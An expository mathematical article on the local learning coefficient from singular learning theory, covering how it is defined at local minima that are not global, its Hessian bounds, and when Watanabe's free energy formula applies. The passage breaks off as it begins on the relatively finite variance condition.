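# The local learning coefficient at minima that are not global: definition, the relatively finite variance condition, and when the free energy formula holds

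## Population loss, learning coefficients and the Bayesian free energy

The local learning coefficient is a number that describes the loss surface of a statistical model, usually a neural network, near a chosen parameter. It measures how fast the volume of nearby parameters with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted extra loss goes to zero. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters that Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 1999. Watanabe's original coefficient is global, meaning that it describes the model's best parameters. Deep learning researchers want a version for the point where training ended, but that point may not be among the best, and the coefficient's statistical meaning is less certain at such points.

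### Model, truth and loss

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each parameter vector $w$ in a set $W \subset \mathbb{R}^d$. For a neural network, $w$ is the list of weights and $x$ is an input together with its label. The data are $n$ independent samples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from an unknown true distribution $q(x)$. A Bayesian also chooses a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters that does not depend on the data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the local coefficient for neural networks, calls the model, true distribution and prior together the model-truth-prior triplet.

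Two losses matter. The population loss is the expected negative log likelihood under the truth, and the empirical loss is its average over the sample:

$$L(w) = -\int q(x)\log p(x|w)\,dx, \qquad L_n(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(X_i|w).$$

Mean squared error and cross-entropy are negative log likelihoods (up to constants), so this covers most ordinary training. Training uses only $L_n$, whereas singular learning theory studies the geometry of $L$.

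The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(q\|p_w) = \int q \log (q/p_w)\,dx$, with $p_w$ short for $p(\cdot|w)$, measures how far the model at $w$ is from the true distribution $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Watanabe (2010) notes in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* that $L(w) = S + D(q\|p_w)$, where the constant $S$ is the entropy of $q$. The loss is therefore at least $S$, with equality exactly when $p_w = q$.

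A global minimum of $L$ is a parameter $w_0$ with the lowest loss in $W$. A local minimum $w^*$ has the lowest loss within some small ball around it. For example, the loss $L(w) = 3w^4 + 4w^3 - 12w^2 + 32$ has zero slope at $-2$, $0$ and $1$, where its values are 0, 32 and 27. The point $-2$ is the global minimum, $1$ is a local minimum that is not global, and $0$ is a local maximum. With more than one parameter, a loss can also have saddles, which are points with zero slope from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ does at the origin. Both definitions of a minimum allow ties, which are common in neural networks, where whole curves or surfaces of parameters can share the lowest loss.

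### Regular or singular, realizable or not

The true distribution $q$ is realizable if some parameter in $W$ reproduces it exactly, and unrealizable otherwise.

Regularity is about how sharply the data pin that parameter down, and the literature uses the word in two senses. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, has both. A *model* is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix (the expected outer product of the gradient of $\log p(x|w)$ with itself, under the model's own distribution) is positive definite everywhere. A *truth* is regular for a model if $L$ has a unique global minimiser and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, is positive definite there. Anything else is singular. All four combinations of the truth-based sense with realizability occur, even in very small models:

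| Truth | Model | True distribution | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, regular | normal, mean $w$, variance 1 | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | $w^2/2$ |
| Unrealizable, regular | normal, mean $w$, variance 1 | normal, mean 0, variance 4 | $w^2/2$ |
| Realizable, singular | $y = a\tanh(bx)$ plus standard normal noise | $y$ is standard normal noise | $\tfrac12 a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)]$ |
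| Unrealizable, singular | normal in the plane, mean $(a, \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1})$, unit covariance | standard normal in the plane | $a^4/2$ |

The tanh model is a neural network with one hidden unit. When either $a$ or $b$ is zero, the other has no effect, so the best parameters form two crossing lines. In the planar model, an example of Watanabe's, the mean runs along a curve that never reaches the true mean at the origin.

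The planar model also shows that a model can be regular in one sense and not the other. It is regular as a model because different values of $a$ give different means and the Fisher information, which is the squared speed of the mean along its curve, is at least 1. But the truth is placed so that the second derivative of the loss at $a=0$ is zero, which makes the truth singular for the model. This cannot happen at a parameter that reproduces the truth, because there the Hessian of $L$ equals the Fisher information.

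### Three definitions of one number

Let $w_0$ be a global minimiser of the population loss $L$, and let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ be the excess loss. If the true distribution is realizable, $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When $L$ is real analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series), the global learning coefficient $\lambda$ and its multiplicity $m$ describe how $K$ behaves near its zeros.

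**Volume.** Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the set where $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon \to 0$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c>0$, a positive rational $\lambda$ and a positive integer $m$. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. Lau and colleagues read this in terms of information: it takes $\lambda$ further bits to specify a parameter set with half the error.

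The **zeta function** is $\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z \varphi(w)\,dw$, defined for complex $z$ with positive real part and extended analytically to the rest of the plane. Its poles are negative rational numbers, and the largest is $-\lambda$, with order $m$. Grouping parameters by their excess loss turns the integral into $\int \varepsilon^z\,dV(\varepsilon)$. If $V(\varepsilon) = c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$ up to $\varepsilon = 1$, this equals $c\lambda/(z+\lambda)$, which has a pole at $-\lambda$. A factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the volume raises the order of the pole to two. Sign conventions differ. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, integrates $K^{-z}$ and takes the smallest positive pole. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) starts from the equivalent fact that $K^{-s}$ has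 a finite integral near the zero of $K$ exactly when $s < \lambda$. Algebraic geometers call $\lambda$ the real log canonical threshold.

**Resolution of singularities.** A theorem of Hironaka from 1964 guarantees a change of variables $w = g(u)$, possibly in several overlapping coordinate charts, after which both the excess loss and the prior are monomials up to a positive factor:

$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)| = b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|, \quad b(u)>0.$$

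Here $|g'(u)|$ is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which $g$ stretches volume. Then

$$\lambda = \min_{\text{charts}}\ \min_j\ \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

with the ratio counted as infinite when $k_j = 0$, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain the minimum. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. In one chart the zeta integral essentially splits into one-dimensional pieces $\int_0^1 u^{2k_jz + h_j}\,du = 1/(2k_jz + h_j + 1)$, and each has its pole at $z = -(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$.

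### Two worked cases

Lau and colleagues illustrate the volume law with two loss functions on the plane, for which all three definitions are easy to check. The weight here is uniform in both cases, and its normalization does not affect $\lambda$.

For $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the set $K \le \varepsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The zeta integral over the unit disc is $\int_0^1 r^{2z}\,2\pi r\,dr = \pi/(z+1)$, which has its pole at $z = -1$. The third route uses the substitution $w_1 = u_1$, $w_2 = u_1u_2$, which has Jacobian $|u_1|$ and turns the loss into $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$. The factor $1+u_2^2$ is positive and does not affect the exponents, so $k_1 = 1$, $h_1 = 1$, and the ratio is $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Swapping the two coordinates gives the other chart and the same value.

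The loss $K = w_1^2w_2^4$ is already a monomial, so it needs no substitution. The ratios are $1/2$ and $1/4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$. On the square $[-1,1]^2$ the zeta function is $4/\big((2z+1)(4z+1)\big)$, whose largest pole is $-1/4$. The area where $K \le \varepsilon$ is exactly $8\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\varepsilon^{1/2}$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ this is 0.76, or 19% of the square, while the disc for the first loss covers less than 0.01% of it.

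The Hessian of $w_1^2w_2^4$ at the origin is the zero matrix, so counting the directions in which the loss curves gives an "effective dimension" of 0, which is wrong because the loss does rise near the origin. The learning coefficient replaces this count. It can vary among equally good parameters. Near $(c,0)$ with $c \neq 0$, the loss is approximately $c^2w_2^4$ and the coefficient is $1/4$; near $(0,c)$, the loss is approximately $c^4w_1^2$ and the coefficient is $1/2$. Lin proves that the global coefficient is the minimum of these pointwise values over all minimisers.

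Most losses take considerable work to put in monomial form. Watanabe's 2012 paper treats a neural network with three parameters and $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, where the resolution needs four charts. In one of them $a = a_3$, $b = b_3$ and $c = a_3b_3(b_3c_3 - 1)$, which gives $K = a_3^2b_3^4(1+c_3^2)$ with Jacobian $|a_3b_3^2|$. The ratios are $(1+1)/2 = 1$ for $a_3$ and $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$ for $b_3$. No chart gives a lower ratio, so $\lambda = 3/4$, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

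A regular truth gives $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$ when the prior is positive at the minimiser, whether or not the truth is realizable. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) states that $\lambda < d/2$ if some minimiser has a degenerate Hessian and the prior is positive there. The condition on the prior matters because Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the Fisher information, vanishes at singularities and raises $\lambda$ to at least $d/2$. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the known result that analytic changes of coordinates do not change the coefficient at interior points, since the Jacobian goes into the weight.

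The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. In the one-unit tanh network $a\tanh(bx)$, if the true function is zero, so the data are pure noise, the excess loss near the origin is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. If the true function is instead $a_0\tanh(b_0x)$ with $a_0$ and $b_0$ nonzero, the minimisers are the two isolated points $\pm(a_0, b_0)$, the Hessian is positive definite at each, and $\lambda = 1$.

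### The free energy theorem

The coefficient matters to statisticians because of the Bayesian free energy,

$$F_n = -\log \int \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

which is minus the log of the probability that model and prior together assign to the data. Lower is better, and Bayesian model comparison ranks models by it. Watanabe's theorem gives its behaviour for large $n$:

$$F_n - nL_n(w_0) \;=\; \log\frac{n^{\lambda}}{(\log n)^{m-1}} \;+\; O_P(1),$$

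where $O_P(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. The logarithm of the fraction is $\lambda\log n$, less a much smaller $\log\log n$ term when $m$ exceeds 1.

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. We factor out $\exp(-nL_n(w_0))$ and approximate the remaining exponent by $-nK(w)$, ignoring the difference between sample and population. Grouping parameters by excess loss again gives $\int e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dV(\varepsilon)$. Parameters with excess loss far above $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, so the integral is comparable to $V(1/n)$, which is of order $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The negative logarithm of the integral is therefore $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant.

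Treating $L_n$ as if it were $L$ is the weak step, because $L_n$ fluctuates around $L$ and the fluctuations may not be small compared with $K$. The theorem therefore requires conditions, including relatively finite variance. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) objects on practical grounds that the theory is purely asymptotic and often requires checking technical conditions after the change of variables.

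For a regular truth, the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, the classical approximation that penalizes a model with $d$ parameters by $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. In general, the penalty is $\lambda\log n$. With a million samples, $\log n$ is about 13.8, so the penalties for the two planar losses would be about 13.8 and 3.5 nats (units of natural logarithm), although each loss has two parameters. In Watanabe's 2024 review, the expected error of the Bayesian predictive distribution also depends on $\lambda$, exceeding its limiting value by $\lambda/n$ to leading order. In this sense, $\lambda$ measures complexity. A low value means that the prior put a lot of probability on parameters nearly as good as the best.

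A low learning coefficient does not imply that the model computes a simple function. Lau and colleagues give a one-parameter counterexample, $f(x,w) = w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$ for $w$ between 0 and 1, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is $1/2$ when the true function is the identity and $1/16$ when it is the lookup table. The sample size $n$ also should not be read as training time. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the theorem concerns a growing sample, whereas a training run moves between basins of the loss on a fixed dataset.

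### Where training stops

Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it is not guaranteed to settle at a point with the lowest available loss. Researchers still use the learning coefficient at the points where it settles. *Patterning* (2026) defines a coefficient at each local minimum by restricting the volume to a neighbourhood of that minimum, as Lau and colleagues do. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats neighbourhoods of parameters along the training path as Bayesian models in their own right.

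A free energy formula that holds at minima that are not global would be useful for comparing regions of parameter space. Watanabe's 2024 review splits the prior into local pieces and finds that the total free energy is, up to smaller terms, the minimum over the pieces of $nL(w_k) + \lambda_k\log n$, where $w_k$ is the best parameter in piece $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its coefficient. A region with a higher loss can therefore have a lower free energy if its coefficient is small enough. For example, if its best loss is higher by 0.001 per sample but its coefficient is lower by 50, it has the lower free energy until $n$ reaches about 670,000, ignoring sampling noise. This comparison assumes that the $\lambda\log n$ formula holds in regions whose best parameter is not a global minimum.

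The global theorem does not justify using the free energy formula at a local minimum that is not global. Suppose $w^*$ is a local minimum with $L(w^*) > L(w_0)$. Once $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that gap, no parameter near $w^*$ has global excess loss below $\varepsilon$, so the global coefficient does not depend on how $L$ behaves near $w^*$. And since $L(w_0) \ge S$, every parameter in a small ball around $w^*$ has loss strictly above $S$, so the truth is unrealizable there. The volume of parameters near $w^*$ with loss within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w^*)$ may still shrink with a definite exponent as $\varepsilon \to 0$, but we still need to define $\lambda$ at $w^*$ and determine whether it is the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy.

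## Defining the coefficient by volume around a local minimum

To define a coefficient at $w^*$, we need to restrict the global definition to parameters near $w^*$ and measure the loss relative to $L(w^*)$ instead of the lowest loss in $W$. Lau and colleagues make both changes, and the resulting definition requires weaker conditions than the ones they list.

A one-parameter model makes the steps concrete. Let $p(x|w)$ be normal with variance 1 and mean

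$$g(w) = 1 + w^4 - 2w^5,$$

and let the true distribution be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is $g(w)^2/2$. At $w=1$ the mean is 0, so the model reproduces the truth and $w=1$ is the global minimum. At $w=0$ the mean is 1 and the loss is higher by $1/2$. Since $g(w) - 1 = w^4(1-2w)$ is positive on both sides of 0, the point $w^*=0$ is a local minimum that is not global.

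### From a ball to an exponent

Because $w^*$ is a local minimum, we can choose a closed ball $B$, centred on $w^*$, in which no parameter has a loss below $L(w^*)$. In the example, $g$ drops below 1 once $w$ passes $1/2$, so any radius under $1/2$ works.

On this ball the excess loss $K^*(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ is never negative. The entropy of $q$ cancels in the subtraction, so $K^*$ is also the difference between two Kullback-Leibler divergences. The next ingredient is the prior volume of the parameters in $B$ with excess loss at most $\varepsilon$:

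$$V(\varepsilon) = \int_{\{w \in B\,:\,K^*(w)\le\varepsilon\}} \varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda(w^*)}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m(w^*)-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda(w^*)$ is the local learning coefficient and $m(w^*)$ is its multiplicity, provided that $B$ is small enough in a sense explained below.

In the example, with a uniform weight, $K^*(w) = w^4(1-2w)(1 + w^4/2 - w^5)$, which is close to $w^4$ near 0. The low-loss set is therefore roughly the interval $|w| \le \varepsilon^{1/4}$, with length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda(0) = 1/4$ with multiplicity 1. At the global minimum $w=1$, the mean $g$ has slope $-6$, the excess loss is about $18(w-1)^2$, and the low-loss set has length about $0.47\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda(1)=1/2$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ the lengths are 0.02 and 0.000047. The low-loss set around $w=0$ is over 400 times longer, even though $w=0$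 is the worse minimum and no parameter near it comes close to reproducing the true distribution.

The zeta function has a local version too. Rescale the prior so that it integrates to 1 on the ball, $\bar\varphi(w) = \varphi(w)/\int_B\varphi$, and set

$$\zeta(z, w^*) = \int_B K^*(w)^z\,\bar\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Its largest pole is $-\lambda(w^*)$, and that pole has order $m(w^*)$. Near $w^*=0$ in the example, the integral behaves like $\int_{-r}^{r}|w|^{4z}\,dw = 2r^{4z+1}/(4z+1)$, which has a pole at $z=-1/4$.

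Lau and colleagues call $(p, q, \bar\varphi)$, with the ball as its parameter space, the local triplet. The model is smaller, the prior is renormalized, and the true distribution is unchanged. In this model $w^*$ is a global minimum, so the geometric methods for global minima apply to it directly.

Once the ball is fixed, the only change to the formulas is that they subtract $L(w^*)$ instead of $L(w_0)$. Subtracting $L(w_0)$ would make the low-loss set empty for small $\varepsilon$ and leave the zeta function with no poles, because $L(w) - L(w_0)$ is bounded away from zero on the ball.

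### What the exponent needs in order to exist

Hironaka's theorem requires a function that is analytic near $w^*$ and not identically zero. $K^*$ is zero at $w^*$, and it meets both conditions whenever $L$ is analytic and not constant. The theorem gives coordinates in which $K^*$ is a monomial, and the formula $\lambda = \min (h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ follows as it does at a global minimum. The theory also covers the boundary of the ball, because it allows parameter sets defined by finitely many analytic inequalities and $\|w-w^*\|^2 \le r^2$ is a polynomial inequality.

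The prior must be continuous and positive at $w^*$. It then lies between two positive constants on a small ball around $w^*$, so $V(\varepsilon)$ lies between those constants times the ordinary volume. The prior therefore does not change the exponent or the power of the logarithm. A prior that vanishes at $w^*$ can change them. In the example, a prior proportional to $w^2$ near 0 gives $V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{3/4}$, so the coefficient is $3/4$ instead of $1/4$.

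The true distribution affects $V(\varepsilon)$ only through the population loss $L$. Two models with the same $L$ therefore have the same coefficient at $w^*$, even if the losses of individual samples fluctuate differently around their mean. Relatively finite variance is a condition on those fluctuations, so the volume law does not depend on it.

Both versions of the paper that introduced the coefficient nevertheless assume relatively finite variance in the formal definition. The first version, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), defines the local coefficient through the free energy. It assumes that $w^*$ minimizes $L$ on the ball, that no minimizer in the ball has a smaller coefficient, and that the local triplet has relatively finite variance. It then applies Watanabe's expansion to the local triplet and takes $\lambda(w^*)$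 from the $\log n$ term.

The 2024 revision, which has two more authors and the title *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defines the coefficient by the volume law in the main text and moves the zeta function and the free energy to an appendix. There Lau and colleagues introduce the hypothesis about nearby minimisers only when they derive the free energy, but they still assume relatively finite variance before they define $\lambda(w^*)$ by the poles of the local zeta function. The poles exist without that assumption, which is needed later, in the step from the exponent to the local free energy.

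### The choice of ball

The volume law on a ball depends on every minimiser in that ball, not only on the one at its centre. Lau, Murfet and Wei have an example in the plane where this matters, with excess loss

$$K(w) = \|w\|^8\,(w_1-1)^2, \qquad w = (w_1, w_2).$$

The minimisers are the line $w_1=1$ and the origin. Near the line, the loss is quadratic in one direction, so the exponent is $1/2$. Near the origin, the loss grows like the eighth power of the distance, so the set where it is below $\varepsilon$ is roughly a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the exponent is $1/4$. The point $w^* = (1, 0.3)$ lies on the line, at a distance of 1.04 from the origin. A ball of radius 0.5 around $w^*$ gives an exponent of $1/2$, but a ball of radius 1.1 also contains the origin and gives $1/4$. Since $w^*$ minimises $L$ on both balls, that condition does not determine the exponent.

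The exponent on a ball is the smallest of the pointwise exponents in it. The hypothesis that no minimiser $P$ in the ball has $\lambda(P) < \lambda(w^*)$ ensures that the smallest is $\lambda(w^*)$.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, avoid the hypothesis by taking a limit. For a compact set $C$ they let $\lambda(L, C)$ be the exponent obtained from the zeta function of $L - \min_C L$, with ordinary volume in place of a prior. The coefficient at a local minimum is then

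$$\lambda(w^*) = \lim_{\delta\to0}\lambda\big(L, \overline{B_\delta}(w^*)\big).$$

They show that the limit exists, and that the exponent stops changing once the radius is small enough. A smaller ball contains less low-loss volume, so its exponent is at least as large as that of the bigger ball. Resolving the singularities once, on the bigger ball, leaves only finitely many candidate values $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. Since the exponent can only rise as the ball shrinks, and can take only finitely many values, it must eventually be constant.

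The hypothesis of Lau and colleagues always holds if the ball $B$ is small enough. Suppose the exponent on $B$ has reached its final value $\lambda(w^*)$, and let $P$ be another minimiser in the interior of $B$. A small enough ball around $P$ lies inside $B$ and so contains no more low-loss volume than $B$, which gives $\lambda(P) \ge \lambda(w^*)$. Minimisers close enough to $w^*$ can therefore be less degenerate than $w^*$ but never more so. The hypothesis restricts only the radius, so every local minimum of an analytic loss has a well-defined coefficient. How small the radius must be depends on where the more degenerate minimisers lie, which nobody knows for a trained network.

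Muta and Imaizumi state their definition for a general loss, not only for a log likelihood, and do not assume relatively finite variance. They assume that the data lie in a compact set and that the loss of a single sample is analytic in the data and the parameters jointly. Around any parameter, they can therefore cover the data with finitely many regions, each with its own convergent power series for the loss, and integrate term by term to show that the population loss is analytic. This argument does not apply to normal noise, which is unbounded, but in the one-parameter example $L$ is a polynomial and so is still analytic.

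### Changes of coordinates

The coefficient does not depend on how one parameterizes the model, as long as the change of parameters is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove this from the volume law. If $\phi$ is the change of coordinates, the two volumes differ by the factor $|\det D\phi|$ inside the integral. Near $w^*$ this factor lies between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so

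$$c_1V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde V(\varepsilon) \le c_2V(\varepsilon),$$

and both volumes have the same exponent and the same power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The proof uses no property of $w^*$ beyond the volume law, so it covers every local minimum. The volume itself is not invariant at any fixed $\varepsilon$, and neither is the Hessian. Replacing $w$ by $10u$ in the loss $w^2$ multiplies the second derivative by 100 but leaves the coefficient at $1/2$. This matters for networks with ReLU units, for instance, where one can scale up the weights into a unit and scale down the weights out of it without changing the function, which alters Hessian-based measures of flatness.

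A change of variables can alter the coefficient if its inverse is not smooth. For example, the substitution $w=u^3$ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse has infinite slope at 0. It turns $w^2$ into $u^6$, and with a uniform prior on $u$ the coefficient falls from $1/2$ to $1/6$. If the uniform prior on $w$ is carried over to $u$ instead, it becomes the weight $3u^2$, and the coefficient is still $1/2$.

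Cullen and colleagues have a version that removes redundant parameters. Their map $\phi$ may send $W$ to a lower-dimensional space, provided its Jacobian has full rank at the minimum and the loss depends on $w$ only through $\phi(w)$. The coefficient is then the same in both spaces. They state the theorem for global minimisers, but a short argument extends it to local ones. A map with full-rank Jacobian is a projection $(v, t) \mapsto v$ in suitable local coordinates. The excess loss $K^*$ depends only on $v$, and integrating over $t$ contributes a positive factor that does not change the poles.

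### A bound from the Hessian

Muta and Imaizumi also prove an inequality at every local minimum of an analytic loss:

$$\operatorname{rank}\nabla^2L(w^*) \le 2\lambda(w^*).$$

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves to second order, so a small coefficient means the loss is flat to second order in most directions. The bound requires no assumption about the true distribution or realizability.

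The proof rests on the splitting lemma, which separates the quadratic part of a function from everything of higher order. Let $r$ be the rank. The lemma provides coordinates $u \in \mathbb{R}^r$ and $v \in \mathbb{R}^{d-r}$ near $w^*$, with $w^*$ at the origin, such that

$$K^* = \|u\|^2 + R(v),$$

where $R$ is non-negative and its value, gradient and Hessian all vanish at $v=0$. To find these coordinates, rotate the axes so that the first $r$ carry all the curvature. For each small $v$ there is exactly one nearby point $u=\sigma(v)$ at which the loss has no slope in the $u$ directions. Measured from that point, the loss is a positive definite quadratic form in $u$ with coefficients that vary with position, and a further change of variables turns it into $\|u\|^2$. What remains is $R(v) = K^*(\sigma(v), v)$. This is a value of the excess loss near $w^*$, so it cannot be negative.

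Since $K^* \ge \|u\|^2$, the parameters with $K^* \le \varepsilon$ all lie in the tube $\|u\|^2 \le \varepsilon$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{r/2}$. Their volume therefore shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{r/2}$, so $\lambda(w^*) \ge r/2$.

The same decomposition gives an upper bound. $R$ is analytic, non-negative and zero to second order, and its lowest-order term must have even degree, since a term of odd degree would change sign. It is therefore at most a constant times $\|v\|^4$. The low-loss set then contains a region of volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{r/2 + (d-r)/4}$, so

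$$\frac r2 \;\le\; \lambda(w^*) \;\le\; \frac{r+d}{4}.$$

In the one-parameter example, the local minimum has $r=0$ and $d=1$, and its coefficient of $1/4$ equals the upper bound. The global minimum has $r=d=1$, so the two bounds coincide. The coefficient equals the lower bound whenever $R$ vanishes identically, which happens when the minimisers near $w^*$ form a smooth surface and the loss has nonzero curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. Lau, Murfet and Wei call such models minimally singular.

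In general the exponents of the two parts add, because the parts depend on separate coordinates. In an example from Muta and Imaizumi, the model is a linear map $UV$ with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and 26 parameters, and the true map has rank 1. At a minimiser where both factors have rank 1, the coefficient is 7. Directly counting the directions that change $UV$ to first order gives a Hessian rank of 12, which accounts for 6 of the 7. The remaining 1 comes from the fourth-order term.

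### A bound that needs a global minimum

Muta and Imaizumi's second theorem concerns the functions that the model can represent near a minimum. Each parameter $w$ gives a loss function $z \mapsto \ell(z,w)$ on the data. The covering number at scale $\tau$ is the smallest number of functions such that every loss function from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the minimum lies within $\tau$ of one of them at every data point. It is a standard measure of the complexity of a set of functions. At a global minimiser $w_0$ they prove that, for suitable constants $A$, $C$ and $\delta$, the covering number is at most

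$$\left(1 + \frac{2A}{\tau - C\delta^2}\right)^{2\lambda(w_0)} \qquad\text{for every } \tau > C\delta^2.$$

The number of parameters does not appear in the exponent. It follows that, with high probability, the gap between population and empirical loss is bounded throughout the ball by a term of order $\sqrt{\lambda(w_0)/n}$ plus a multiple of $\delta^2$.

This theorem has two assumptions that the rank bound does without. Some parameter must attain the lowest loss that any function could attain, which for the usual losses amounts to realizability. And at every global minimiser the covariance of the single-sample gradients must be at most a constant multiple of the Hessian:

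$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(\nabla_w\ell(Z,w_0)\big) \preceq \alpha\,\nabla^2L(w_0).$$

For a log likelihood, realizability implies the inequality with $\alpha=1$, because the covariance and the Hessian both equal the Fisher information matrix.

The proof uses the inequality once, for a direction $v$ in which the Hessian is zero. The mean gradient vanishes at a minimum, so the expected square of $v\cdot\nabla_w\ell(Z,w_0)$ equals its variance, which the inequality bounds by $\alpha\,v^\top\nabla^2L(w_0)v = 0$. Moving the parameter along $v$ therefore leaves the loss of every sample, not just the average, unchanged to first order. The loss functions in the ball then vary in only $r$ directions, up to an error of order $\delta^2$, and the rank bound allows $r$ to be replaced by $2\lambda(w_0)$.

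At a local minimum that is not global, the mean gradient is still zero and the rank bound still holds, but the covariance inequality may fail. It holds at $w^*=0$ in the one-parameter example because the model's mean has zero slope there, so no sample's loss changes to first order. It fails in Watanabe's planar model, where the model's mean is $(a, \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1})$ and the true mean is the origin. At $a=0$ the Hessian is zero, but the gradient for a sample $x$ is $-x_1$, which has variance 1, so no constant $\alpha$ satisfies the inequality. Muta and Imaizumi leave the extension to other local minimisers as an open problem.

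### Saddles and ReLU units

At a saddle, no ball satisfies the definition, since every ball around the point contains parameters with negative excess loss. For $K^* = w_1^2 - w_2^2$, half of any disc around the origin has $K^* \le 0$. The volume $V(\varepsilon)$ tends to half the area of the disc instead of zero, so the exponent is 0 and contains no information about the saddle. The zeta function also fails, because a negative number raised to a complex power has no single natural value.

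One could use $|K^*|$ instead. For this saddle, the area where $|K^*|\le\varepsilon$ is of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which gives an exponent of 1 and a multiplicity of 2. But this area measures the thickness of the level set through the saddle and excludes the parameters with lower loss, which a Bayesian posterior or an optimizer would favour. The exponent also does not distinguish saddles from points where the loss has a nonzero slope, since the volume where $|K^*|\le\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$ at those points and the exponent is again 1. The 2023 version refers to "critical points", which include saddles, in its abstract and experiments, but its hypotheses cover only minima.

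The volume law can fail if the loss is smooth but not analytic. The function $e^{-1/w^2}$, with value 0 at $w=0$, has derivatives of every order and a strict minimum there, but the set where it is at most $\varepsilon$ has length $2/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. This does not fit the law for any $\lambda > 0$ and positive integer $m$. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU units are analytic in their parameters, so they avoid this problem. ReLU units compute $\max(0,t)$, which is not analytic because it has a kink at 0.

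An exponent may still exist for a ReLU network. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the loss is squared error, the parameter space splits into finitely many regions with polynomial boundaries, and $L$ is a polynomial on each. A volume law then holds on each region, so it holds for the total. However, the connection to the Hessian is lost. For example, if a single unit outputs $\max(0,w)$ and the correct output is 0, the excess loss is $w^2/2$ for positive $w$ and 0 otherwise. Half of every interval centered at $w^*=0$ has zero excess loss, so the coefficient there is 0. The second derivative at that point is 1 from the right and 0 from the left, so the rank of the Hessian is undefined, and using the value from the right would violate the bound.

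Muta and Imaizumi tested the rank bound on small GELU and ReLU networks at five parameter settings that all compute the zero function, which was also the true function. They estimated the coefficients by sampling because exact values were not available. For the GELU networks, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was at most roughly twice the estimated coefficient. The ReLU results did not clearly support the bound. But the coefficients were estimates and many eigenvalues were close to zero, so the experiment cannot distinguish a failure of the bound from an error in the estimates.

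## The relatively finite variance condition and its part in the proof

The volume law involves only the population loss, but the free energy also depends on the random sample, through $L_n$. For $\lambda(w^*)$ to be the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy, the randomness in $L_n$ must be controlled at the parameters that contribute most to the integral. Watanabe's condition for this is relatively finite variance.

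The condition concerns the log density ratio

$$f(x,w) = \log p(x|w^*) - \log p(x|w),$$

which is the extra loss at $w$, compared with $w^*$, on a single observation $x$. It is negative for observations that $w$ fits better than $w^*$ does. Its mean under the true distribution $q$ is the excess loss $K^*(w)$. From here on, $\mathbb{E}$ means expectation under $q$.

### Two requirements

Lau and colleagues list two requirements. The first is essential uniqueness: all minimisers in the parameter set give the same probability distribution. The second is a bound on the second moment of $f$. There must be a constant $c>0$ such that, for every $w$ in the set,

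$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)] \;\ge\; c\,\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)^2].$$

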